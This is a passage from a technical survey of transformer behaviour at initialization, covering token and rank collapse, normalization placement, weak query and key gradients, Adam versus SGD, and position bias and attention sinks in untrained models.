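Noci and colleagues prove that the correlation tends to 1 with depth for any fixed nonzero strength. When $\alpha^2$ is a constant divided by the total depth $L$, it tends to a limit below 1, unless the tokens were parallel from the start. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) appears to contradict this in its literature review, where it states that scaling by $1/\sqrt{l}$ can only delay collapse. The difference may come down to what $l$ means. If $l$ is the number of the layer, the growth factor of $C$ is

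$$\prod_{l=1}^{L}\left(1+\frac1l\right) = L+1,$$

which has no upper limit, so collapse does arrive, though slowly. If every layer instead uses the total depth, the factor is $(1+1/L)^L$, which never exceeds $e \approx 2.72$.

### Post-Norm and Pre-Norm

Normalization determines how large each layer's output is relative to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why Post-Norm (Post-LN) models start closer to collapse than Pre-Norm ones. They measure similarity as $t = C/(nN)$. This version includes each token's similarity to itself, so it equals $1/n$ for perpendicular tokens of equal length and 1 for identical tokens.

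Their derivation replaces causal attention with the prefix-averaging matrix and assumes that all pairs of tokens are equally correlated. For long sequences, the expected change in one attention layer is then approximately

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{s\,t(1-t)}{1+s\,t}.$$

The number $s$, which they call the amount of attention, is the squared ratio of the attention output's size to the stream's size when all tokens are alike. The approximation is the same as Noci and colleagues' recursion for unmasked attention, with $s$ in place of $\alpha^2$. For 2,048 tokens, the exact formula with the causal mask differs from the approximation by less than about 1% once $t$ exceeds 0.05.

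The formula is simpler in terms of the odds $t/(1-t)$, which each layer multiplies by $1+s$. A Post-Norm model rescales the stream after every layer, so $s$ stays constant. With value and output weights of variance $1/(3d)$, $s$ is $1/9$, and 48 layers multiply the odds by $(10/9)^{48} \approx 157$. Without feed-forward layers, a similarity of 0.05 would grow to 0.89. For a Pre-Norm model, Wang and colleagues take the squared size of the stream to be proportional to depth, which makes $s$ fall as $1/l$. The odds then grow as a power of depth instead of exponentially.

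They tested the theory on their 48-layer decoder at initialization, with weight variance set to one, two and four times the standard value. The formula predicted the sign and rough size of the increase in each layer, though its predictions visibly differed from the measured values. As predicted, similarity rose quickly and then levelled off in the Post-Norm model, and rose more gradually in the Pre-Norm model.

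Their second test gives stronger evidence about the cause. They subtracted a multiple $\alpha$ of the prefix-averaging matrix from the attention matrix, which should multiply the effective amount of attention by $(1-\alpha)^2$. Similarity grew less as $\alpha$ increased, and at $\alpha = 1$ most of the growth disappeared. The averaging common to all untrained heads therefore causes most of the increase, and the heads' individual random patterns add little. However, high initial similarity does not always ruin training, since the same Post-Norm model trained stably at a lower learning rate.

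Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, finds that the same ratio of layer output to stream also matters in networks without attention. Everett studies stacks of feed-forward blocks and measures the effective rank of the input-output Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes to the input alter the output. This rank collapses with depth in Post-Norm networks but levels off in Pre-Norm networks. Where the rank had fallen to 1–2% of the width, accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-10 dropped toward chance. Because the Jacobian describes changes to a single input vector, its rank can collapse without different tokens becoming alike. Everett agrees with Wang and colleagues on how normalization placement affects the ratio but measures a different consequence.

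### The dispute over what prevents collapse

Dong and colleagues consider skip connections crucial for keeping tokens distinct. They treat the network as a sum of paths, each of which either passes through one head or skips ahead at every layer. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, there are $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths through exactly $l$ heads, and the short ones do little averaging across tokens. In a trained six-layer model that had memorized random binary labels, paths through a single head achieved an accuracy above 0.8, while long paths did little better than guessing. They prove only that some weights, such as value weights of zero, preserve the differences between tokens at any depth.

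Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, goes further and argues that adding attention output to the stream generically raises the rank of a rank-deficient token matrix. This is compatible with the tendency toward perfect correlation that Noci and colleagues prove, because rank and correlation are different measures. In the 12-layer example above, the tokens have a correlation of 0.97, yet the token matrix has lost at most one dimension, because adding the same vector to every token cannot erase the differences between them. Cirrincione's result allows for exceptional inputs, such as completely collapsed tokens. Identical tokens receive identical attention outputs, so a skip connection cannot separate them again.

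Dong and colleagues write that layer normalization "plays no role", and Cirrincione proves more precisely that, under mild conditions, it leaves the dimension spanned by the differences between tokens unchanged. According to *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, Wu and colleagues showed in 2024 that attention with layer normalization can settle at any rank from 1 to full. These results are compatible because normalization can preserve the rank in a single step and still affect the rank reached after many steps. Cirrincione notes that Wu and colleagues also found classes of value matrices for which the tokens still collapse exponentially. The placement of normalization has a separate effect, which is to change how much attention adds to the residual stream.

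**Feed-forward layers.** Dong and colleagues find that feed-forward layers can slow collapse. In their bound, $c$ gains a factor $\lambda$, the most by which such a layer can stretch differences. But this only loosens an upper bound and does not show that random feed-forward layers push tokens apart. In untrained models, the effect depends on the activation function:

- A linear layer leaves the correlation unchanged, as in the recursions of Noci and colleagues.
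- A ReLU layer raises it. ReLU has no negative outputs, so its outputs share a positive average. Even two perpendicular inputs produce outputs with a correlation of $1/\pi \approx 0.32$.
- SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the input and is common in recent language models, lowers it slightly. In the setting of Wang and colleagues, attention raises a similarity of 0.5 by about 0.026, and SwiGLU lowers it by at most 0.011.

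The second matrix of a feed-forward layer reduces how much ReLU makes representations alike. Everett compared 512-layer Pre-Norm networks with one or two matrices per block. With one matrix, the shared averages of successive blocks pointed in similar directions and added up, until a single direction held essentially all of the squared size of the representations. With a second random matrix, each block's average pointed in a new direction, and the strongest direction held 70% of the squared size, so unrelated inputs still became substantially alike.

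**Dropout.** During training, dropout sets a random fraction $p$ of a vector's entries to zero and scales up the rest. Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Get Stable*, derive how it combines with a ReLU feed-forward block, without the skip connection. An input correlation $r$ becomes

$$(1-p)\left(\frac1\pi + \frac r2 + \left(\frac12-\frac1\pi\right)r^2\right).$$

With $p = 0.1$, the block lowers correlations above about 0.65. Dropout after an attention block reduces the output correlation from nearly 1 to about $1-p$. Kedia and colleagues conclude that token correlation in a full model settles below 1, and simulations with Xavier initialization confirm this. They attribute the reduction partly to ReLU, but at $p = 0$ the formula gives a value above $r$ for every $r$ below 1, so the reduction comes from dropout. Dropout separates tokens by deleting different random entries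 from each. These differences contain no information about the text, and they disappear when the model is in use because dropout is switched off. Kedia and colleagues also show that residual scaling prevents collapse without dropout, which agrees with Noci and colleagues.

### Collapse in longer contexts

In *Mind the Gap*, Naderi, Nait Saada and Tanner (2024) describe a second form of collapse, which appears as the context grows rather than as layers are added. They model an attention matrix by drawing independent positive random numbers with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, then dividing each row by its sum. For normally distributed scores with variance $v$, $\sigma^2 = e^v - 1$.

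Such a matrix averages tokens, so it leaves them unchanged if they are all identical. The direction in which all tokens are equal therefore has eigenvalue 1 at every context length $n$. The largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector, also tends to 1 as $n$ grows, but the second-largest shrinks as $2\sigma/\sqrt n$. The difference between the two is called the spectral gap. With $\sigma = 1$ and 1,024 tokens, the second-largest singular value is about 0.06, so what the tokens share passes through the layer at nearly full strength while every other pattern across the sequence shrinks by a factor of at least 16.

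Naderi and colleagues measure collapse by the stable rank of $XX^\top$, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. They study a model that has no skip connections and whose width grows along with the context. They prove that if the inputs are perpendicular unit vectors, the stable rank tends to 1 at every layer, including the first, as the context grows.

In the first layer, however, token similarity is $e^{-v} = 1/(1+\sigma^2)$ at any context length, by the calculation at the start of this section. The many weak patterns hold a fixed share of the total squared size, but they barely affect the stable rank because each one is tiny. From the second layer on, the two measures agree. In the random-matrix model, the average correlation after two layers is about $1-\sigma^4/n$, or 0.999 with $\sigma = 1$ and 1,024 tokens. It approaches 1 as the context grows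 because the second layer averages over more independent differences. Naderi and colleagues show that ordinary attention fits the model in the first layer, given perpendicular tokens and long keys. For deeper layers, the independence of the attention matrices remains an assumption.

With skip connections, a longer context can have the opposite effect. In the recursion for perpendicular tokens, 12 layers at full strength give a correlation of 0.97 for 128 tokens but 0.80 for 1,024. The average of $n$ perpendicular unit vectors has squared length $1/n$, so a longer context makes the average shorter, while the skip connection keeps each token's own vector at full length. The theorem about context length therefore does not apply directly to a complete transformer.

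The remedy that Naderi and colleagues propose is to subtract the uniform part from every attention matrix:

$$A^\perp = A - \frac1n\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

The weights in each row then sum to zero, and the head outputs only its deviation from a plain average. This removes the gap, and the stable rank grows in proportion to the context length. The remaining output is only of order $1/\sqrt n$, so their model uses value weights with variance 1 instead of $1/d$. Wang and colleagues test the same subtraction on causal attention with the prefix-averaging matrix.

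### Tokens as particles on a sphere

A more mathematical line of work, by Borjan Geshkovski, Philippe Rigollet and colleagues, treats tokens as particles that attract one another. Depth plays the role of time $\tau$, and normalization keeps every token on a sphere of radius 1. In the simplest version, which Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, surveys, the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and a token moves according to

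$$\frac{dx_i}{d\tau} = P_{x_i}\left(\frac{\sum_j e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}\,x_j}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_k}}\right).$$

The projection $P_{x_i}$ removes the component along $x_i$, so the token stays on the sphere. The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly a token's attention is weighted toward tokens close to it, and $\beta = 0$ gives uniform attention.

In three or more dimensions, any finite number of tokens converges to a single point from almost every starting position, for any $\beta \ge 0$. If all tokens start in the same hemisphere, they converge exponentially fast. The proof uses an interaction energy that rises as tokens approach each other. Every resting state other than a single cluster is a saddle point of this energy, and tokens converge to these saddle points only from exceptional starting positions.

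Tokens can take so long to converge to a single cluster that a model of finite depth ends before they do. When $\beta$ is large and the tokens begin in well-separated groups, each group contracts in a time of order $\beta$, but the groups then remain apart for a time exponential in $\beta$. They attract each other very weakly because attention concentrates on nearby tokens. While the groups are separate, they preserve distinctions between tokens that would be lost in a single cluster. Eventually the closest two groups merge, and the remaining groups again stay apart for a long time.

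Normalization also affects how quickly tokens become alike. Once the tokens are close together, $1-\rho$ shrinks as $e^{-2\tau}$ with Post-Norm and as $1/\tau^2$ with Pre-Norm. With Pre-Norm, successive layers add nearly the same vector, so the stream's length grows in proportion to $\tau$ while the differences between tokens stay about the same. If the layers instead had independent random value matrices, they would add vectors in unrelated directions, the squared length would grow in proportion to $l$, and $1-\rho$ would shrink only as $1/l$.

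Rigollet's survey also considers a single attention layer without a skip connection as the context length $n$ grows, with $\beta = \gamma\log n$ and cosine $\rho$ between every pair of input tokens. If $\gamma < 1/(1-\rho)$, the outputs become parallel. Above that threshold, each token attends almost entirely to itself and the cosines stay at $\rho$. The threshold depends on matching queries and keys, which give each token its highest score with itself. Random query and key matrices do not produce this preference.

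In *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) study a continuous distribution of tokens instead of a finite number. When $\beta$ is small enough, the distribution converges exponentially to one point if it starts with a finite mean square density and an average position away from the centre of the sphere. For $\beta$ of 100 or more, they construct a resting state that is not a single cluster, so tokens can stay apart permanently. This does not contradict the result for finitely many tokens, which excludes exceptional starting positions and does not automatically extend to infinitely many tokens.

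Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, considers causal attention with general matrices. The first token attends only to itself, so it turns toward the leading eigenvector of the value matrix, the direction that the matrix stretches most. In 2024, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet conjectured that if the value matrix has distinct positive eigenvalues, all later tokens end up at that direction or its opposite. Yi disproves this with two tokens in a plane and the value matrix $\mathrm{diag}(8,3)$. The first token settles at $(1,0)$. With a suitable query-key matrix, the second can rest at $(-0.8, 0.6)$, where it gives one third of its attention to the first token and two thirds to itself. Its attention output is then

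$$\tfrac13(8,\,0) + \tfrac23(-6.4,\,1.8) = (-1.6,\,1.2) = 2\,(-0.8,\,0.6).$$

The output points in the token's own direction, so the token does not turn. The position is stable, and in a simulation, 38% of 20,000 random starts ended at a resting state of this kind. Another of Yi's examples has three stable clusters at least 90° apart. But if the largest eigenvalue is repeated and the others are sufficiently smaller, every resting state except full agreement is unstable.

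Most of these results assume the same weights at every layer and no feed-forward layers. An untrained transformer draws new matrices for each layer, so its layers share no eigenvector that tokens could align with at every depth, and no stable query-key pattern that could keep them apart. The particle model's uniform averaging at $\beta = 0$ applies most directly to an untrained transformer. The evidence from trained models is closest to the theory when layers share weights. In ALBERT, which uses one set of weights for all its layers, the cosines between tokens move steadily toward 1 with depth.

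## Why query and key weights receive weak gradients at the start

Training can change a head's attention only by changing its scores, so the gradient of the query and key weights passes backward through the softmax. The size of this gradient depends on how much the visible tokens differ. The value weights receive a gradient even when all tokens are identical, because their gradient doesn't pass backward through the softmax.

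### The gradient at uniform attention

If one score changes slightly, all the attention weights in its row respond:

$$\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial s_{im}} = a_{ij}\,(\delta_{jm}-a_{im}),$$

where $\delta_{jm}$ is 1 if $j=m$ and 0 otherwise. At uniform attention this becomes

$$\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial s_{im}} = \frac1n\left(\delta_{jm}-\frac1n\right).$$

With four visible tokens, raising one score by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises that token's weight by $3\varepsilon/16$ and lowers each of the others by $\varepsilon/16$. With 1,024 tokens, the same change raises the weight by just under $\varepsilon/1024$.

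Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss $\mathcal L$ with respect to the head's output for token $i$. That output is the mean value $\bar v$, so

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial s_{im}} = \frac1n\; g_i\cdot(v_m-\bar v).$$

Attending more to token $m$ changes the output only if the token's value differs from the average. To get the gradient of a query, these terms are multiplied by the keys and added up. The differences $v_m-\bar v$ sum to zero, so whatever the keys have in common cancels as well. Only the tokens' centred covariance remains:

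$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_m (x_m-\bar x)^\top(x_m-\bar x).$$

With tokens written as row vectors, the gradients of the query and value weights are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial W_Q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big(\sum_i x_i^\top g_i\Big)W_V^\top\,\Sigma\,W_K, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial W_V} = \bar x^\top\sum_i g_i .$$

The query gradient depends on the differences between tokens, and the value gradient on their mean. The key gradient also contains $\Sigma$.

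Noci and colleagues calculate the average size of these effects over random weights. Their Lemma 3.1 concerns the attention layer's output $S$ instead of the loss. Written in terms of $\Sigma$, it states

$$\mathbb E\left\lVert\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_V}\right\rVert^2 = d\,n\,\mathbb E\lVert\bar x\rVert^2, \qquad \mathbb E\left\lVert\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_Q}\right\rVert^2 = \sigma_v^2\sigma_k^2\,d\;\mathbb E\left[\lVert X\rVert^2\,\lVert\Sigma\rVert^2\right],$$

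where $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the variances of the value and key weights, and a matrix norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Theorem 3.2 extends the result to the loss. If all tokens entering a layer are identical, $\Sigma$ is zero, and so are the gradients of that layer's query and key weights. Skip connections around the layer do not change this, because the vectors they carry do not depend on its queries and keys. The tokens must be equal in length as well as direction, because if they are different multiples of one vector, the token matrix has rank 1 but $\Sigma$ is not zero.

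### How size, similarity, width and length matter

To compare the two gradients, Noci and colleagues take Gaussian tokens whose entries have variance $\sigma_x^2$ and whose pairwise correlation is $\rho$. With weights of variance $1/d$ and $d_k=d$, and assuming that the tokens' length and correlation vary independently, they obtain

$$\mathbb E\left\lVert\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_V}\right\rVert^2 = \sigma_x^2\,d^2\,\big(1+\rho(n-1)\big), \qquad \mathbb E\left\lVert\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_Q}\right\rVert^2 = \sigma_x^6\,\frac{n-1}{n}\,(1-\rho)^2\,d\,(n+d).$$

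The value expression is linear in the input variance, and the query expression is cubic. Doubling the length of every token vector therefore doubles the gradient norm for values but multiplies the gradient norm for queries by eight. Layer normalization removes this imbalance by fixing $\sigma_x$ at 1.

Token similarity has opposite effects on the two gradients. For a width of 768 and 1,024 normalized tokens, the formulas give these ratios:

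| Correlation between tokens | Query gradient norm relative to value gradient norm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.034 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 |

The query gradient is larger than the value gradient when tokens are uncorrelated, but a correlation above about 0.001 is enough to make it smaller. With GPT-2's weight standard deviation of 0.02, every ratio in the table is about 0.31 times as large, because the query gradient also includes the key and value weights as factors. In untrained Post-LN models without residual scaling, Noci and colleagues measured query and key gradients that shrank with depth and value gradients that grew.

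If tokens are correlated and the sequence is much shorter than the width, adding tokens increases the value gradient but barely changes the query gradient. Once the sequence is much longer than the width, the squared norms of both gradients grow in proportion to the sequence length $n$. In this case, doubling the width quadruples the squared norm for values but only doubles it for queries.

### Small gradients in the trainable regime

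Giorlandino and Goldt repeat the calculation without assuming uniform attention. For one query, what matters is the sum of the squared entries of the softmax derivative:

$$D = \sum_{j,m}\left(\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial s_{im}}\right)^2 = Y - 2Y_3 + Y^2.$$

$Y$ is the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of the squared attention weights, and $Y_3$ is the sum of the cubed attention weights. In the limit of infinite width, the squared norm of the query gradient is proportional to $q(q-p)^2D$, where $q$ is the tokens' scaled squared length and $p$ is their scaled dot product. The published formula has $p$ in place of $q-p$ in the last term. This appears to be a mistake, because it would make the squared norm negative when the tokens are perpendicular and one of them receives all the attention.

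Below the critical scale $\beta_c$, both $Y$ and $Y_3$ tend to zero as the sequence grows, so the query and key gradients vanish even if the tokens are all different. The slip does not affect this conclusion. Giorlandino and Goldt call this a paradox, because the gradients vanish below $\beta_c$ and the model starts in entropy collapse above it, but models that start below $\beta_c$ do train.

Query and key gradients don't vanish at uniform attention partly because real sequences are finite. At uniform attention, $D$ is $(n-1)/n^2$, or about 0.001 for 1,024 tokens, compared with 0.25 if two tokens shared all the attention equally. The gradient norm depends on the square root of $D$, so it is about 16 times smaller in the uniform case, which is still far from zero. Using an argument they describe as non-rigorous, Giorlandino and Goldt estimate that $Y$ shrinks as $n^{-1+\beta^2/\beta_c^2}$,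 so for small $\beta$, doubling the sequence length roughly halves $Y$.

Finite width also limits the decline. Dividing Noci and colleagues' squared query norm by the number of tokens $n$ gives about $(1-\rho)^2(d^2/n+d)$ for normalized inputs. Only the first term shrinks as the sequence grows. The second is missing from the infinite-width result because it is negligible next to $d^2$.

According to Giorlandino and Goldt, the gradients vanish only at initialization. In the first backward pass, embeddings receive a gradient through the skip connections, whatever the value of $\beta$. Updating the embeddings breaks the symmetric arrangement of tokens that the calculation depends on.

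Their training runs show that a low $\beta$ does not by itself prevent learning. They trained 60-layer BERT-style models with the HuggingFace library's default query and key initialization, which they estimate gives $\beta\approx0.02$, far below the threshold of 1.41. The models learned with skip connections of strength 1.5 or 2, but not at strength 1, where the theory predicts rank collapse. Spreading attention over many distinct tokens makes the gradient small but leaves it pointing in a useful direction, which is lost when the tokens are identical.

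### What Adam can correct

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam instead updates each weight $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v+\epsilon}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ a small constant. If the gradient is steady and $\epsilon$ is negligible, the ratio is 1 or −1, and the weight moves by $\eta$ however small its gradient is.

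In *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that gradients in the attention modules of 18-layer translation models differed widely in size, while Adam's updates were of similar size throughout. They concluded that this is why transformers need adaptive optimizers, but they did not conclude that unequal gradients cause unstable training. In their Post-LN models, gradients vanished with depth only in the decoder, the half that writes the translation. Replacing that decoder with a Pre-LN one fixed the vanishing gradients, but training still diverged.

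"Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers" (Liu et al., 2020) attributes training instability to small weight changes that add up across layers. When the weights of an $N$-layer model change randomly, the change in output grows in proportion to $N$ with Post-LN and to $\log N$ with Pre-LN. Adam makes the updates equal in size but does not remove this amplification.

Noci and colleagues later tested whether correcting the gradient sizes would make Adam unnecessary. They used SGD to train a translation model with six encoder and six decoder layers, without normalization and with residual scaling. They also multiplied the attention scores by a constant, which changes the size of the query and key gradients. Adding the constant raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 32.79 to 35.69. A Post-LN model trained with Adam scored 35.39. But the constant also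 changes how sharply the heads attend, so the test does not isolate the effect of gradient size. *DNT* (2025) instead trains with momentum SGD by placing normalization layers to restrain the gradients passing between layers.

Later work has broadened the explanation from gradients to curvature. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that curvature at initialization differs greatly between query, key, value and MLP weights. They then built networks without attention whose curvature varied similarly between layers, and SGD failed on these too. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) likewise reports that SGD can match Adam when blocks of weights have similar curvature, as in convolutional networks, but does worse when their curvature differs.

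*Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (Tomihari and Sato, 2025) connects the two accounts. Blocks with large gradients tend to have high curvature, so SGD needs a small learning rate, which barely changes the other blocks. Updates that use only the sign of each gradient, a simplified form of Adam, are much less sensitive to these differences in gradient size. The Gini coefficient of the gradient norms is 0 when all are equal and approaches 1 when a few dominate. In randomly initialized models, it was 0.88 with Pre-LN and 0.94 with Post-LN. The theory covers fine-tuning rather than training from scratch.

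Unequal blocks explain only part of Adam's advantage over SGD. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) confirms that they widen the gap, but finds that larger batches help Adam whether or not the blocks differ.

Adam's compensation also has limits:

- **Identical tokens.** A gradient of exactly zero gives a step of zero, and once the squared gradient falls well below $\epsilon$, the step shrinks along with the gradient. Giorlandino and Goldt's collapsed 60-layer model failed even though they used AdamW, a variant of Adam.
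- **Noisy gradients.** Each step uses a small batch of data, so a weak gradient can have the wrong sign. Tomihari and Sato's guarantee for sign-based updates requires the probability of a wrong sign, weighted by gradient size, to stay below one half. At 0.4, their bound on the number of steps is 25 times higher than without sign errors. Similar tokens shrink the signal and the batch noise together, though, so similarity alone need not make the signs less reliable.

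### Gradient amplification between layers

The gradient $g_i$ that reaches a head has already passed through all the later layers. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, studies how its size changes on the way. The measure is the averaged partial Jacobian norm:

$$\mathcal J^{l',l} = \frac{1}{nd}\,\mathbb E\left\lVert\frac{\partial X^{l'}}{\partial X^{l}}\right\rVert^2.$$

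This quantity measures how strongly the token vectors at layer $l'$ respond to changes in those at an earlier layer $l$, and therefore how much a gradient grows or shrinks as it travels back from $l'$ to $l$, but it does not measure the gradient of any weight matrix. It is the mean squared singular value of the Jacobian, as *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) notes of a similar quantity.

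Alekseev assumes uniform, unmasked attention and long sequences. A small change to one token then barely affects the average that a head outputs, so to a first approximation attention layers leave the norm unchanged, and the MLPs cause the growth. Because a Pre-LN model normalizes a stream whose squared size grows in proportion to depth, block $b$ multiplies the norm by only about $1+\zeta/b$. Over $B$ blocks, the amplification back to block $b$ is

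$$\left(\frac Bb\right)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{\tfrac12\sigma_{21}^2}{\tfrac12\sigma_{21}^2+\sigma_{OV}^2},$$

where $\sigma_{21}$ and $\sigma_{OV}$ give the scale of the MLP and value-output weights. In a standard vision transformer, $\zeta$ is about 2/3. Going back from block 128 to block 8 then multiplies the squared gradient by about 6.

Some recent designs replace layer normalization with a function applied to each entry separately, such as $\tanh(\alpha h)$ or $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha h)$. The growth per block then falls only as $1/\sqrt b$. The total amplification grows as $e^{(\sqrt B-\sqrt b)/\sqrt\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ depends on the weights and on $\alpha$, which is faster than any power of depth but slower than exponential growth in depth.

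Query gradients can be too weak to be useful even when the Jacobian norm is well behaved. In Alekseev's theory, tokens in a Pre-LN model become perfectly aligned as depth grows, which removes the query and key gradients in the deepest layers even though gradients between layers grow only moderately. With the tanh-like functions, the cosine similarity between tokens approaches a limit below 1, so some differences between tokens survive, but the gradients between layers grow faster.

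Alekseev tested the predictions on vision transformers using the CIFAR-100 image dataset. In the middle and deep blocks of an untrained 128-block model, theory and measurement typically differed by a factor of less than 1.25. During training, models with the erf function learned more slowly as depth increased and eventually failed, while the Pre-LN models learned at about the same rate at every depth. With a smaller starting $\alpha$, the erf models failed only at greater depths, but a starting value of 0.1 slowed learning substantially. Alekseev ran each setting once, mostly for 10 to 20 passes through the data, so the results show large differences in early stability but provide little evidence about final accuracy.

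## Position and token preferences in untrained models

An untrained model's output already depends more on some positions in the text than on others. In some architectures, the model also ranks a few vocabulary tokens first far more often than expected by chance. The position preference comes from the causal mask and is the same for every seed, while the preferred output tokens depend on the random weights.

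### Influence after several layers

The Cesàro matrix $M$ describes one causal layer with uniform attention, and $M^2$ describes two. For four tokens,

$$M^2 \approx \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 & 0\\ 0.61 & 0.28 & 0.11 & 0\\ 0.52 & 0.27 & 0.15 & 0.06\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row shows how much the last token depends on each of tokens 1 to 4. After a single layer, all four values would be 0.25. The second layer also takes a plain average, but all four vectors it averages already contain the first token, which makes up all of position 1, half of position 2, a third of position 3 and a quarter of position 4. The fourth token is present only in position 4.

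Chowdhury derives the pattern for any depth. Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the context, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In a long sequence, the influence of position $x$ on the last token after $L$ attention layers has the density

$$\rho_L(x) = \frac{\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{L-1}}{(L-1)!}.$$

A random walk gives the same formula. The walk starts at the last token and, in each layer, steps to a visible token chosen at random. Each step multiplies $x$ by a random number between 0 and 1, and the product of $L$ such numbers has exactly this density. One layer spreads influence evenly across the context, while two layers give the first tenth 33% of it. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the walk takes 9.2 layers on average to reach the first token, where it stays. After 24 layers, the first token has more than 99.9% of the influence.

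### The effect of skip connections

To include skip connections, Chowdhury models a layer as $(1-\alpha)I + \alpha M$, where $\alpha$ is now the share that comes from attention. The density becomes

$$(1-\alpha)^L\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{L}\binom Lr\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{L-r}\,\frac{\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}.$$

The first term is a spike at the last token, which reaches the output through the skip connections alone. The sum covers paths that pass through attention in $r$ layers and skip the rest. For 24 layers, 2,048 tokens and $\alpha = 0.1$, the model gives these values:

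| Input token | Share of the influence on the last output |
|---|---|
| First | 2.4% |
| 1,024th | 0.023% |
| Second to last | 0.010% |
| Last | 8.0% |
| Equal share, for comparison | 0.049% |

Influence falls all the way to the second-to-last token and then jumps at the last, although Chowdhury calls this profile U-shaped. The paper also describes a "dead zone" in the middle, where influence is of order $1/(L-1)!$, or about $4\times10^{-23}$ for 24 layers. But this factor applies only to paths that use attention in every layer. Most paths skip attention in most layers, so in the example the middle token keeps about half of an equal share of influence.

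*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) lets the attention share differ between layers. It proves that, with bounded weights, the influence collapses onto the first token as depth grows if the shares sum to infinity, but not if the sum is finite. A constant share therefore leads to collapse, and so does one that falls as $1/l$ with the layer number $l$. Real models can be far too shallow for this collapse to occur. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the random walk needs 92 layers on average to reach the first of 2,048 tokens.

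Position encodings can add their own preference. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance, and Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that such penalties shift influence toward recent tokens. The penalties are fixed in advance, so this shift is present before training. Rotary embeddings, by contrast, barely change how influence is distributed across positions in an untrained model.

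### Untrained and pretrained models compared

In Chowdhury's test of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B, the measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the formula's prediction. Untrained 12- and 24-layer GPT-2 models showed the same general shape.

A pretrained Qwen2-0.5B still depended most on the two ends of the context. Averaged over 200 documents, the most influential position had about 1,000 times the influence of the least influential one, compared with about 100 times before training. Training also spread the spike at the last token over the final 10–15% of the context, so the broad preference for recent text is learned. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the pretrained model had further spikes in influence at the joins, while the untrained model had none there.

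These results are relevant to the "lost in the middle" problem, in which language models use information in the middle of a long text less well than information at either end. Chowdhury argues that the architecture creates this weakness and that ordinary training does not remove it. The comparison is consistent with that argument, but it doesn't show that the trained profile is left over from the untrained one. Training widened the gap tenfold, and it may independently favour the ends of a text.

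The measurement is also easier to interpret before training than after. Chowdhury takes the gradient of the sum of the model's outputs over the whole vocabulary. This sum need not reflect what the model predicts, because adding the same amount to every output changes the sum but not the predicted probabilities. In an untrained model, the sum is one random direction among many and is probably representative of them, but training may give it a special role. Chowdhury also notes that the gradient does not directly measure how accurately a model retrieves information.

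Herasimchyk and colleagues used pretrained models. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, including skip connections in the predictions, with measured attention shares, reduced the average distance between predicted and actual influence from 0.62 to 0.09. Chowdhury objects that measuring shares in trained models cannot isolate what the architecture contributes. The test on untrained Qwen2 avoids this problem.

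### Influence is not attention weight

An attention sink is a token that receives a large attention weight. In an untrained model, the first token has a large influence without being a sink. In the example above, the last token gives the first token only 1/2,048 (0.05%) of its attention in each layer, but the influence builds up over many layers, and the first token contributes 2.4% of the last output.

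Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, count a head as a sink head if the first token receives more than 30% of the attention, averaged over all queries. Under uniform attention, this average is

$$\frac1n\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n\right),$$

or 0.4% for 2,048 tokens. When they trained models of about 120 million parameters, there were no sinks at the start. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) dates the first sinks in the language model Pythia 1B to step 3,000, about 2% of the way through training. They appeared in the middle and later layers, and the lowest four layers never developed any.

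An attention sink can also have little influence. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the language model Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS, a special token that marks the beginning of the sequence. BOS has a very short value vector, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream when it attends there. Chowdhury suggests that the influence profile is the true origin of attention sinks, but this account still needs an explanation of how a token that contributes a lot becomes one that receives attention and often contributes little.

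### The variance explanation of attention sinks

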